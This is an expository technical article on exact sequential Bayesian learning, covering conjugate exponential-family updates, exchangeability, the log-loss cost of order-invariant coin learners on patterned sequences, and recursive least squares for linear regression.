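# Exact sequential Bayesian updates with exponential families, and the cost of ignoring data order

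## How a Bayesian learner can replace its data with a short summary

In Bayesian inference, a learner, whether a person or a program, represents its beliefs about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and uses Bayes' rule to revise that distribution as data arrive. Some Bayesian learners can take in one example at a time, throw it away, and still finish with exactly the beliefs they would have reached by studying the whole data set at once. Some of these need only a fixed amount of memory, however many examples arrive. The best-known learners of this kind also finish with the same beliefs whatever order the examples came in, which is harmless unless the order carried information, because the learner loses that information.

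Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature z of a cold room, in degrees Celsius, and has a noisy thermometer. Before taking any reading, the engineer thinks z is probably within a degree or two of zero, and expresses this as a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). This is the *prior*, the distribution over the unknown quantity before the data. If each reading equals the true temperature plus normal noise of variance 1, a reading of 2 has a probability density proportional to exp(−(2 − z)²/2). Treated as a function of z, with the reading fixed, this expression is the *likelihood*, which peaks at z = 2. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the data. Here the posterior is normal with mean 1 and variance 0.5, so the engineer's best guess has moved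 halfway from 0 to the reading.

### Bayes' rule as a recursion

Now let readings x₁, x₂, and so on arrive one at a time. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(z | x₁, …, xₜ) = p(xₜ | z, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(z | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The denominator does not involve z, so it only rescales the result, and the learner can leave it out until the end. If the readings are also independent of one another once z is fixed, then earlier readings add nothing to what z already implies about xₜ, and the first factor shrinks to p(xₜ | z). What remains is the *sequential update*:

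p(z | x₁, …, xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | z) · p(z | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Each posterior serves as the prior for the next example, and no information is lost. After x₁, the posterior is proportional to p(x₁ | z) p(z). Using this as the prior for x₂ gives a posterior proportional to p(x₂ | z) p(x₁ | z) p(z). *Batch learning*, which takes the whole data set at once, gives the same result because it multiplies the prior by the likelihood of both readings. *The Bayesian Reflex* (Bhattacharya, Roy and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows the general case by induction. If the sequential and batch posteriors agree after t − 1 examples, multiplying by the likelihood of the next example makes them agree after t, because the rescaling constants from the earlier steps cancel.

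This argument holds for any family of distributions, including the normal. It also holds without the independence assumption, provided the learner keeps the longer factor p(xₜ | z, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The learner may have to store earlier examples to evaluate this factor, but the product of the factors is still the probability of all the data given z, so the posterior is still correct.

Lê (2025), in *Batch learning equals online learning in Bayesian supervised learning*, proves a very general version of this result for the conditionally independent case. Earlier proofs assumed either discrete data or distributions that all have densities with respect to a common measure. Lê's proof requires neither assumption and lets the data follow different distributions at different inputs. In one standard regression model, the recursion becomes the Kalman filter, an algorithm from around 1960 that estimates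 the state of a system from noisy measurements. The extra generality changes little for everyday models, but it shows that exact sequential updating doesn't depend on a special family of distributions or a special prior.

However, the equality applies to exact posteriors. Many learners cannot compute or store the exact posterior, so they replace it with a simpler distribution at every step, and errors carry over from one step to the next. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) gives conditions under which the accumulated error stays negligible, though even then the sequential result is only "nearly identical" to the full posterior.

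### What the exponential family adds

The recursion specifies what the learner must compute, but not how much it must store. The posterior is a function of z proportional to p(z) p(x₁ | z) ⋯ p(xₜ | z). For many models, the only way to write down this product is to list all the x's, so the learner has to keep all its data.

To discard its data, a learner must keep a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that gives the same posterior as the full data. For ten tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic. *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) quotes R. A. Fisher's 1922 definition, under which a statistic is sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the unknown quantity. A complete copy of the data also meets this definition, so sufficiency alone does not save memory. The learner needs a sufficient statistic whose length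 stays fixed as more data arrive.

Exponential families provide one. An *exponential family* is a set of distributions of the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ)),

where θ is the unknown quantity (the z of the recursion). T(x) is a vector of fixed length that depends on the example alone, and η(θ) is a vector of the same length that depends on the unknown quantity alone. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A(θ) makes the total probability 1, and h(x) collects whatever else depends only on the example. So x and θ meet in one place, the product η(θ)·T(x). The Poisson distribution, a common model for counts such as telephone calls per hour, is an instance. Its formula θˣ exp(−θ)/x! equals (1/x!) exp(x log θ − θ), which makes T(x) = x, η(θ) = log θ and A(θ) = θ.

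For n conditionally independent examples the likelihoods multiply, so their logarithms add:

log p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) = Σ log h(xᵢ) + η(θ)·Σ T(xᵢ) − n A(θ).

The h terms do not involve θ, so they cancel when the posterior is normalized. The posterior therefore depends on the data only through the vector Σ T(xᵢ) and the count n. When a new example x arrives, the learner adds T(x) to the vector and 1 to the count. If a switchboard logs 3, 5 and 1 calls in three successive hours, the learner needs to store only the total, 9, and the number of hours, 3. After a million hours it will still store two numbers, though they will have more digits. Under regularity conditions, only exponential families allow a summary with a fixed number of values.

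So far the prior could be anything. The learner can keep the prior's formula on file, hold the two running totals beside it, and multiply them together whenever it needs the posterior. The trouble is the rescaling, which requires an integral that may have no neat solution. A *conjugate prior* is one whose form the update preserves, so that only its parameters change. For an exponential family it looks like the likelihood itself:

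p(θ | χ, ν) ∝ exp(η(θ)·χ − ν A(θ)).

Multiplying by the likelihood of x changes χ to χ + T(x) and ν to ν + 1 but keeps the form of the prior. For Poisson counts, this prior is a gamma distribution. If the switchboard's prior has χ = 4 and ν = 2, the three hours above update these to χ = 13 and ν = 5. The prior acts as if four calls had been logged in the two hours before the record began.

### Where conjugate priors came from

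The general method goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In *The Early Statistical Years* (Fienberg, 2008), Raiffa recalled that critics had found the Bayesian approach to statistics too hard to use, so he and Schlaifer looked for ways to simplify it. They found an algebraic way to get from prior to posterior for distributions with sufficient statistics of fixed dimension. In the same conversation, Fienberg said that special cases had been around since at least the nineteenth century, but that he knew of no other source with the approach in full generality. *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* (Fink, 1997) also credits Raiffa and Schlaifer.

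A family of priors is usually called conjugate if it is "closed under sampling", meaning that updating a prior in the family always gives another member of the family. *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families* (Diaconis and Ylvisaker, 1979) traces this definition to Raiffa and Schlaifer, among others, and shows that it is too weak to pick out the priors people actually use. For a coin with unknown chance p of heads, the accepted conjugate family is the beta family, whose densities are proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying all of these densities by the same positive bounded function of p gives another closed family, because an update changes only a and b. Nearly any prior for a coin therefore belongs to some family that is conjugate under this definition.

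What distinguishes the standard priors is a property of their averages. Diaconis and Ylvisaker work with families in which T(x) is x itself, and they treat η, the quantity that multiplies x, as the unknown. Their conjugate prior is a density over η, proportional to exp(η·χ − νA), where A is now a function of η. For the thermometer this changes nothing, because there η is simply z. For Poisson counts η is log θ, and rewriting the prior as a density over θ brings in an extra factor 1/θ. The switchboard's χ = 4 and ν = 2 then stand for a density proportional to θ³ exp(−2θ), with a mean of 4/2 = 2 calls an hour, where the earlier formula, read as a density over θ, gives θ⁴ exp(−2θ) and a mean of 2.5. With the prior set over η, write n₀ for ν and x₀ for χ/ν. After n examples with average x̄, the posterior expectation of the family's mean is

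(n₀x₀ + n x̄) / (n₀ + n),

a weighted average of the prior guess x₀ and the observed x̄. Diaconis and Ylvisaker suggest thinking of n₀ as a prior sample size, the number of examples that the prior is worth. They also proved a converse: if the posterior expectation is linear in the data in this way, the prior must be the conjugate one, provided the observations can take any value in some interval. Discrete data need more care. With n tosses of a coin, linearity pins down only the first n + 1 moments of the prior (its mean, its mean square and so on), and priors outside the beta family can share those.

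### Three thermometer readings

In the cold-room example, the thermometer shows 2, then 4, then 3. Up to a factor that depends only on x, the likelihood of a reading x is exp(xz − z²/2), so T(x) = x and A(z) = z²/2. The conjugate prior, proportional to exp(χz − νz²/2), is normal with mean χ/ν and variance 1/ν. The engineer's prior N(0, 1) corresponds to χ = 0 and ν = 1, and each reading x adds x to χ and 1 to ν. The table shows the learner's updates for the readings in the order 2, 4, 3 and then in reverse.

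| Readings taken | χ and ν, order 2, 4, 3 | Mean | χ and ν, order 3, 4, 2 | Mean | Variance in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 2 and 2 | 1 | 3 and 2 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| Two | 6 and 3 | 2 | 7 and 3 | 2.33 | 1/3 |
| Three | 9 and 4 | 2.25 | 9 and 4 | 2.25 | 1/4 |

The batch calculation gives the same result. Fink's formula for a normal mean takes the prior mean m and variance v, the noise variance σ², and n readings with average x̄, and gives a posterior mean of (σ²m + vn x̄)/(σ² + vn). In the example, this is (0 + 3 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 2.25. In *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024) show the sequential and batch formulas for the normal case side by side. Because the formulas are equivalent, they can use either one. Their system learns new material one example at a time, but while training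 its neural networks, when all the examples are available, they use the batch sum because parallel hardware can compute its terms together.

The intermediate means do depend on order, because after two readings one learner has seen 2 and 4 while the other has seen 3 and 4. An engineer who had to set the cooling after the second reading would set it differently in the two cases. After the third reading, both learners have seen the same evidence and hold the same belief.

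The stored pair is a sufficient summary only for someone who accepts the model. Readings of −10, 19 and 0 also add up to 9, so they would leave the learner with the same mean of 2.25 and variance of 0.25. An engineer who saw those readings would conclude that the thermometer was broken, but could not tell this from the two stored numbers.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The final rows match because a sum is the same in any order. This relies on the assumption that the readings are *conditionally i.i.d.*, meaning independent and identically distributed given z. Each reading then contributes a factor p(x | z) to the likelihood, with the same function p regardless of its position in the sequence, and the order of the factors does not change their product. Order is therefore irrelevant in any conditionally i.i.d. model, whether or not it belongs to the exponential family.

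A model that gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability is *exchangeable*. The thermometer model is one example. Before each reading, the learner can predict it with a normal distribution centred on the current mean. If the readings arrive in the order 2, 4, 3, their densities under these predictions are about 0.104, 0.016 and 0.237. In the reverse order, the densities are about 0.030, 0.041 and 0.331. The product of the three densities, which is the joint density of the readings, is roughly 0.0004 in both orders.

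Exchangeable observations can be dependent, as Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) illustrate with two urns in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn, keeps the choice secret, and then draws balls from that urn, putting each one back. Suppose 80% of the balls in one urn are black and 20% in the other. Black then white has probability ½(0.8 × 0.2) + ½(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16, and so does white then black. If the draws were independent, the probability would be 0.25, since each colour has probability one half on any single draw. The draws are dependent because each provides evidence about which urn was chosen. After one black ball, the chance of another rises from 50% to 68%.

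The urn is a simple case of a general result that Bruno de Finetti published around 1930. An infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable exactly when it behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden chance θ from some distribution and then repeatedly tossed a coin with that chance of heads. Later versions cover other kinds of data. Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Bayesian Theory*, explain what this means for someone who starts from beliefs about observable events and distrusts talk of unknown parameters. Anyone who judges that order is irrelevant in a sequence that could go on forever is already reasoning as if there were a parameter, a likelihood and a prior. The parameter is the long-run frequency of heads, and the prior is their beliefs about that frequency.

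The condition that the sequence could continue forever matters. Bernardo and Smith consider three outcomes of which exactly one is 0, with each position equally likely to hold it. This sequence is exchangeable, but it can't be extended to a fourth outcome and remain so, because any three of the four would have to contain exactly one 0, and no string of four satisfies that. Tosses of a coin with unknown bias couldn't produce the original three either, because a coin that can land 0 once can do so again.

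### Pulling the three properties apart

The thermometer learner has three properties, each with a different source. Its updates are exact because they follow Bayes' rule, its memory is fixed because the likelihood has exponential-family form, and the order of the data does not matter because the data are assumed to be conditionally i.i.d. Other models have some of these properties but not all.

Take order first. Bernardo and Smith discuss tosses of a drawing pin, which can land point up or on its side. If one person tosses one pin in the same way throughout, most people would judge the results exchangeable. If an all-metal pin makes the odd-numbered tosses and a plastic-coated pin the even-numbered ones, they might judge each pin's results exchangeable but not the combined sequence. A learner who knows about the alternation can give each pin its own unknown chance of landing point up and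 keep separate counts for each. That is a handful of stored numbers and an exact posterior. But the sequence up, side, up, side now counts as two successes out of two for the metal pin and none out of two for the coated one, while up, up, side, side counts as one out of two for each. The learner is exact, has a fixed memory and is sensitive to order. (Shuffling would do no harm if each result carried a label naming its pin. Here the position is the label.)

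An update can be exact and still need a growing memory. Lê works through the Dirichlet process, a prior over whole distributions rather than over a few parameters. Its update adds one unit of weight at the value just observed, which is exact and doesn't depend on the order of the data. But the list of weights gets longer with every value that has not appeared before. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) has a more surprising case, because it uses exponential families throughout. The model has an infinite list of unknown numbers, and each example concerns one of them, picked at random. Each unknown has its own closed-form conjugate posterior, but new unknowns keep appearing, so the memory can still grow in proportion to the number of examples. The proposed remedy is to update only the first m unknowns on the list, which slows the growth but gives up exactness.

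Reaching the same result for any data order does not by itself show that a learner makes good inferences. A learner that ignored its data would also do this, and it would need very little memory.

Lee and colleagues conflate exactness with fixed memory when they describe the exponential family as the only one capable of "efficient and lossless" sequential updating. The claim is right if "efficient" means that the memory stays fixed, but updating is lossless for every model whose posterior the learner can carry forward in full. They add that forgetting is inevitable outside the exponential family unless the memory is large enough, which is a limit on storage. Their setting also shows that order-independence is a property of the learner's model and may not hold for the data. Each training stream consists of several distinct tasks in sequence, but the normal update adds up the contributions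 of the examples and would reach the same posterior if someone shuffled the tasks together.

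## Coin flips: exact learning by counting, and its cost on patterned sequences

For a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads, exact updating requires only counting, and the loss from ignoring order can be calculated in bits. Let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A flip x has probability pˣ(1 − p)¹⁻ˣ, which equals exp(x log(p/(1 − p)) + log(1 − p)). This is the exponential-family form with T(x) = x, so the learner needs to store only the number of heads and the number of flips.

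### Two counts and a prediction

Write Beta(a, b) for the coin's standard conjugate prior, the beta density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. A head adds 1 to a, and a tail adds 1 to b. After n flips with h heads the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + n − h), and the probability of heads on the next flip is the posterior mean:

(a + h) / (a + b + n).

So the prior has the same effect as observing a heads and b tails. With a = b = 1, the prior is flat and the formula becomes (h + 1)/(n + 2). MIT OpenCourseWare's 2016 lecture notes *Universal compression* trace this rule to Laplace, who used it to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow.

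Suppose the flips come out 1, 1, 0. The flat-prior learner gives these outcomes probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. For the order 0, 1, 1 the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which also multiply to 1/12. A Pólya urn gives the same predictions, and *Do Finetti* (2024) lists it among the sequences that are exchangeable but not independent. The urn starts with one black ball and one white, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The urn's contents change with every draw, yet its output has the same distribution as flips of a coin whose fixed bias was picked uniformly at random.

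When there are more than two possible outcomes, as with a die or a text, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta. It has one parameter aⱼ for each outcome j, and its density over the outcome probabilities pⱼ is proportional to the product of pⱼ^(aⱼ − 1) over all j. Each observation adds 1 to the parameter of the outcome that occurred. If outcome j has come up nⱼ times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is (aⱼ + nⱼ)/(Σa + n), where Σa is the sum of the prior parameters. With a flat prior, where every aⱼ is 1, a learner who has seen two sixes in six rolls of a die gives another six a probability of (1 + 2)/(6 + 6), or one quarter.

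### The price of not knowing the bias

We can compare learners by their *log loss*, measured in bits. A learner's log loss on a flip is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 3 bits if it was 1/8, and zero if it was 1. Since the probabilities of successive flips multiply, their losses add up, and the total is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the whole sequence. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that this total is also, up to rounding, the length to which a compressor could shrink the sequence by using the learner's predictions.

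We can compare a learner with the *best fixed coin*, the value of p chosen after seeing all the flips, which is h/n. The learner predicts less well because it lacks that hindsight. Krichevsky and Trofimov (1981), in *The performance of universal encoding*, judged this loss "acceptably small". The estimator named after them sets a = b = ½, so it predicts heads with probability (h + ½)/(n + 1). For an alphabet of |A| symbols, the rule becomes (nⱼ + ½)/(n + |A|/2), as set out in *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification*.

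Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, prove that the Krichevsky–Trofimov learner assigns every sequence of n flips at least 1/(2√n) of the probability that the best fixed coin assigns it. The learner's log loss is therefore at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits higher than that coin's, which is about 3.2 bits for 20 flips and 11 bits for a million. This bound requires no assumption about where the data came from. When heads and tails are both common, the excess is close to ½ log₂ n + 0.33 bits, according to an expansion in *Practical Binary Adaptive Block Coder*.

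The flat prior has no such guarantee. On twenty tails in a row, the best fixed coin has zero log loss, while the flat-prior learner has a loss of log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits and the Krichevsky–Trofimov learner has a loss of 3.0 bits. After a million tails, their losses are 19.9 and 10.8 bits. The Krichevsky–Trofimov learner adapts faster to a very lopsided coin because its prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1. It does slightly worse on balanced data. With ten heads and ten tails, its loss exceeds the best fixed coin's by 2.5 bits, compared with 1.9 bits for the flat-prior learner.

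Laplace's estimator has twice the error of Krichevsky's only when p is at or near 0 or 1. This explains why two published results seem inconsistent. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) reports that Krichevsky's error is half of Laplace's, while a calculation from MIT OpenCourseWare, which leaves out those values of p, gives Laplace's flat prior the same leading term as Krichevsky's, ½ log₂ n. In the worst case, no predictor can improve on ½ log₂ n by more than a constant.

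### Why every reordering gets an equal share

Both learners are exchangeable, meaning that the probability they give a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its flips. If a sequence has M distinct orderings, including its own, an exchangeable model gives each the same probability q. These are different outcomes, so their total probability Mq is at most 1, and the log loss on the sequence is at least log₂ M bits. For n flips with h heads, M is n!/(h!(n − h)!). For more than two symbols, M is n! divided by the product of the factorials of the symbol counts.

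Severo (2024), in *Random Permutation Codes*, gives the identity behind this bound. Under an exchangeable model, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its counts divided by M. The learner therefore needs log₂ M bits for the order in addition to the bits for the counts. *Compressing combinatorial objects* (2016) splits the information in a sequence the same way for independent draws from a known distribution. Severo aims to save the log₂ M bits when storing things that have no meaningful order, such as the rows of a database. A learner predicting a sequence can't save them, because it has to predict each flip.

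Now take the sequence 0101… of length 20. Its ten heads and ten tails can be arranged in 184,756 orders, so every exchangeable learner has a log loss of at least log₂ 184,756 = 17.5 bits on this sequence. The flat prior makes all 21 possible head counts equally likely, which adds log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits, for a total of 21.9. The Krichevsky–Trofimov learner has a loss of 22.5 bits.

Predicting one half for every flip would have given a total loss of 20 bits, less than either learner's. After each 0, the learner has counted one more 0 than 1, so it gives the 1 that follows a probability below one half. After each 1, the counts are equal and the learner returns to one half. This repeats for as long as the sequence continues.

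No prior over the coin's bias, conjugate or otherwise, can bring the log loss on this sequence below 20 bits. Under any such prior, the sequence's probability is an average of the probabilities that the individual coins give it, weighted by the prior, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the fair coin's 2⁻²⁰. Only a model that is certain of exactly ten heads in twenty flips achieves 17.5 bits. That model describes a shuffled deck of ten red and ten black cards, which runs out after twenty draws.

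The bound requires an exchangeable model, not just a learner whose stored numbers come out the same for every order. For example, a program could store only the number of flips so far, and predict 1 with near certainty when that number is odd and 0 when it is even. Its final state is the same for every order of the same flips, yet it predicts 0101… almost perfectly. It can beat the bound on this sequence because it gives 1010… almost no probability. The beta learner cannot use the number of flips this way, because its predictions come from a model in which the position of a flip makes no difference.

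### Separate counts after 0 and after 1

Suppose a second learner keeps two pairs of counts, one for flips that follow a 0 and one for flips that follow a 1, each with its own flat prior. It gives the first flip probability 1/2. In the twenty-flip sequence a 1 follows a 0 ten times, and a 0 follows a 1 nine times. A flat-prior learner gives m identical outcomes in a row probability 1/(m + 1), so the whole sequence has probability

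½ × 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/220,

and costs log₂ 220 = 7.8 bits. This learner is still an exact Bayesian with a small fixed memory, since its transition counts are a sufficient statistic under its own model. From the seventh flip onward it pays less than any exchangeable learner possibly could.

The difference grows with n. For even n, the reordering bound is about n − ½ log₂(πn/2) bits, which is roughly linear in n. The learner with separate counts uses 1 + log₂(n/2) + log₂(n/2 + 1) bits, or roughly 2 log₂ n.

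| Length of 0101… | Least possible for an exchangeable learner | Flat prior, one pair of counts | Flat priors, separate counts after 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.5 bits | 21.9 bits | 7.8 bits |
| 100 | 96.3 bits | 103.0 bits | 12.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 994.7 bits | 1,004.7 bits | 18.9 bits |

The same happens with more symbols. A traffic light that goes through green, amber and red ten times produces thirty observations with about 5.6 trillion distinct reorderings, so an exchangeable learner has a total log loss of at least 42.3 bits. A learner that predicts each colour from the previous one, with a separate flat Dirichlet prior for each previous colour and probability 1/3 for the first observation, has a total log loss of 19.5 bits.

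MIT OpenCourseWare describes an early compression method, due to Fitingof, that shows where the saving comes from. Fitingof's method gives a sequence a code length equal to the logarithm of its number of reorderings, plus an overhead that grows like log n. An extension counts only the reorderings that also preserve how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs. The only such reordering of 0101… is the sequence itself, so its code length is only the overhead.

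A learner can also use the gap to test whether order matters. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) take the probability assigned to the data by separate Krichevsky–Trofimov counts for flips after a 0 and after a 1, and divide it by the probability under the best fixed coin. If the flips are exchangeable, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the learner checks it. On the alternating sequence, the ratio passes 20 at the tenth flip and is about 17,000 at the twentieth. Ramdas and colleagues prove that it grows exponentially whenever the long-run frequency of 1s differs after a 0 and after a 1, and that it falls to zero on exchangeable data.

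They also give a pattern that defeats it, 00110011…, in which 0 and 1 are equally common after either symbol, so a learner that looks back one flip cannot distinguish the pattern from a fair coin. Over twenty flips, the flat-prior learner with separate counts has a total log loss of 22.7 bits, compared with 21.9 for the learner that ignores order. Keeping separate counts for each pair of preceding flips, and assigning probability 1/2 to each of the first two flips, reduces the loss to 11.8 bits. Tracking order helps only if the model can represent the kind of order in the data.

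### What the extra counts cost when order is noise

When the flips do come from an ordinary coin, the chance of heads is the same after a 0 as after a 1. The learner with separate counts then learns the same number twice, each time from about half the data. According to Stanford Data Compression Class' *Context Tree Weighting*, a learner that keeps s separate pairs of Krichevsky–Trofimov counts needs at most s(½ log₂(n/s) + 1) more bits for n flips than the best values in hindsight. This is ½ log₂ n + 1 for one pair and log₂ n + 1 for two. The second pair therefore adds about ½ log₂ n bits, or 5 bits for a thousand flips and 10 for a million. Two adjustable numbers fit the past slightly better than one, but over a long run of ordinary flips this saves less than a bit on average.

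The rule of ½ log₂ n bits for each added parameter holds well beyond coins, and the number of parameters grows quickly with context. Ramdas and colleagues count dᵏ(d − 1) of them for an alphabet of d symbols when the learner looks back k places. For text in 26 letters and a space, that is 26 parameters with no context, 702 with one character of context and 18,954 with two. On ten thousand characters, the rule gives about 170 bits for the first set and about 4,700 for the second. It fails for the third, which has more parameters than there are characters. The rule is a large-sample approximation, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that it needs far fewer parameters than observations.

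When all M reorderings of a sequence are equally likely, no learner can have an average loss below log₂ M bits over them. The probabilities it assigns them add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1/M, and because minus the logarithm is convex, the average loss is at least log₂ M. The learner that had a loss of 7.8 bits on 0101… must therefore have a loss above log₂ M on some other arrangements of ten heads and ten tails. Severo shows how to turn any model into an exchangeable one with the same distribution over counts, by spreading its probability evenly over the reorderings of each sequence. If the order is random, the same convexity argument implies that the exchangeable model does at least as well on average as the original.

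### When to bet on invariance

Whether to use one pair of counts or two depends on how well each flip predicts the next and on how many flips there will be. Suppose each flip repeats the previous one with probability 0.6. Heads and tails are still equally common, so the best model with a fixed heads probability needs 1 bit per flip, while a predictor that knew the 0.6 would need 0.971. At a saving of 0.029 bits per flip, it takes roughly a hundred flips to make up for the extra bits used in learning the second pair of counts. On a shorter sequence, the order-invariant learner is likely to predict better, even though its model is false. If the repeat probability is 0.9, the saving is 0.53 bits per flip, which makes up for the extra bits almost immediately.

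A learner that doesn't know which case applies can assign each sequence the average of the two models' probabilities. That average is at least half of the larger probability, so the learner's log loss is at most 1 bit more than the better model's. Its loss is 8.8 bits on the alternating sequence of length 20, and 22.3 bits on 00110011… because neither model can express that pattern.

Willems and colleagues extend the hedge to every way of choosing contexts up to a fixed length D. They arrange the possible contexts in a tree and average at each branching point, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. With D = 2, the tree needs seven pairs of counts. The hedged learner's total loss is then at most 1 bit more than that of a Krichevsky–Trofimov learner that ignores order, and at most 3 bits more than that of one with separate counts for all four pairs of preceding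 flips, which are needed to predict 00110011….

This narrows the case for strict invariance. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated symmetry principles such as exchangeability as requirements of rationality, especially in his early work on inductive logic. A reasoner who follows this requirement and expects the flips to go on forever would lose at least one bit per flip on 0101…, however long the pattern lasted. It is hard to see why rationality should demand this when accepting one extra bit of loss in total would avoid most of it.

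Invariance is better justified when something outside the data has made the order random, such as shuffling the examples or drawing them as a random sample. The order-invariant learner is then right by construction, and it also has the smallest table to store, which matters more as the alphabet grows. Time series, which Brogueira and Figueiredo call obviously non-exchangeable, lack that justification, and falsely assuming exchangeability may add a fixed loss on every observation.

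Between these cases, the data can only partly settle the question. Ramdas and colleagues point out that no test can detect every departure from exchangeability. If the first flip used one coin and all later flips another, the sequence would not be exchangeable, but a single flip is too little evidence to show it. Missing that departure would barely worsen the learner's predictions. Missing a pattern that continues but needs a longer context than the learner's models allow does more harm, because it worsens the predictions at every flip.

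## Linear regression: exact updating within a fixed set of functions

A Bayesian learner can fit a line to data the same way it counts heads, by keeping a few running sums and discarding each example. In linear regression, an example pairs an output y with a list x of d numbers, called *features*. Multiplying each feature by an unknown weight and adding the results gives wᵀx, and y equals this sum plus normal noise of known variance σ². The features can be any functions of a raw input u. Features 1 and u give a straight line with an intercept, and 1, u and u² give a parabola. Both models are called "linear" because wᵀx is linear in the weights.

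### Two sums and a mean

Let the prior over w be normal with mean μ₀ and precision matrix Λ₀. A *precision matrix* is the inverse of a covariance matrix, so larger values stand for firmer beliefs. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is

−½(w − μ₀)ᵀΛ₀(w − μ₀) − Σ(y − wᵀx)²/(2σ²).

Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms that contain w turns this into −½wᵀΛw + wᵀq, where

Λ = Λ₀ + Σxxᵀ/σ² and q = Λ₀μ₀ + Σxy/σ².

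Here xxᵀ is the d × d table of products of pairs of features. The log posterior is quadratic in w, so the posterior is normal. Its precision is Λ and its mean is Λ⁻¹q, the point where the quadratic peaks. The cold-room thermometer is the case with a single feature that always equals 1, where Λ and q are the earlier ν and χ.

Since Λ is symmetric, the learner stores d(d + 1)/2 numbers for it and d for q. The total is 65 numbers for ten features and about half a million for a thousand, regardless of how many examples arrive. Adding an example takes time proportional to d², but solving for the mean from scratch takes time proportional to d³.

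The examples are no longer identically distributed, because each output depends on its own features. The order of the examples still doesn't affect the posterior, provided each y stays paired with its x. If one of the features is the previous output, shuffling the outputs changes the pairs, so the result of the same exact update depends on their order.

### Recursive least squares

A learner that needs the mean after every example can avoid the d³ step by storing the covariance S = Λ⁻¹ and the mean m in place of Λ and q. For each new example it computes a gain,

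g = Sx / (σ² + xᵀSx),

then adds g(y − xᵀm) to the mean and subtracts g(Sx)ᵀ from S. The mean moves in proportion to the prediction error, and moves further when the learner is still uncertain about the weights that this example tests. All of this takes time proportional to d², and in exact arithmetic it gives the same posterior as inverting Λ afresh.

Engineers call this algorithm *recursive least squares*. Gauss discovered it in 1821, and R. L. Plackett rediscovered it in 1950. It is usually stated without probabilities, as a way to find the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors plus a penalty for moving away from an initial guess. *Regularization-Induced Bias and Consistency in Recursive Least Squares* (2021) gives the theorem that its answer equals the batch answer after every example. The Bayesian posterior mean minimizes the same quantity, with the prior supplying the penalty.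 The Bayesian reading also gives a meaning to S, which the plain algorithm uses only to compute the gain.

The textbook chapter *Linear Models for Regression* describes the least-mean-squares algorithm, a sequential method that needs less memory and computation than exact updating and stores only the d weights. After each example, it adds a fixed learning rate times the prediction error times the features to the weights. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, it ends at 2.75 on the thermometer readings 2, 4, 3 and at about 2.38 on 3, 4, 2, because the fixed rate gives later readings more weight. The exact learner ends at 2.25 both times because its gain shrinks from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, which gives every reading equal weight.

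### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Suppose the true function is y = u², and the learner observes outputs 1, 0 and 1 at u = −1, 0 and 1. It fits a straight line with an intercept to m repetitions of these three points. Each pass adds diag(3, 2)/σ² to the precision and (2, 0)/σ² to q, where diag(3, 2) is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2. As m grows, the prior's influence vanishes and the fitted line approaches a flat line at 2/3, while the data's contribution to the precision, m·diag(3, 2)/σ², grows without limit.

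The table shows each learner's belief about the height of the curve at u = 0, where the true value is 0. The calculations use σ² = 1 and independent N(0, 1) priors on the weights.

| Repetitions m | Straight line: mean | Standard deviation | With u² added: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.612 |
| 100 | 0.664 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

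After ten thousand repetitions, the truth is about 115 standard deviations from the straight-line learner's estimate. The straight-line learner also has less uncertainty than the learner with the right features, which has an extra weight to estimate.

The formula for Λ contains the features but no outputs, so a learner with known noise becomes equally certain whatever the outputs are, even when the fit is bad. If the learner instead estimated the noise from the data, it would treat the curvature as noise with a variance of 2/9, the average squared error around the flat line, and its uncertainty about the line would still shrink towards zero.

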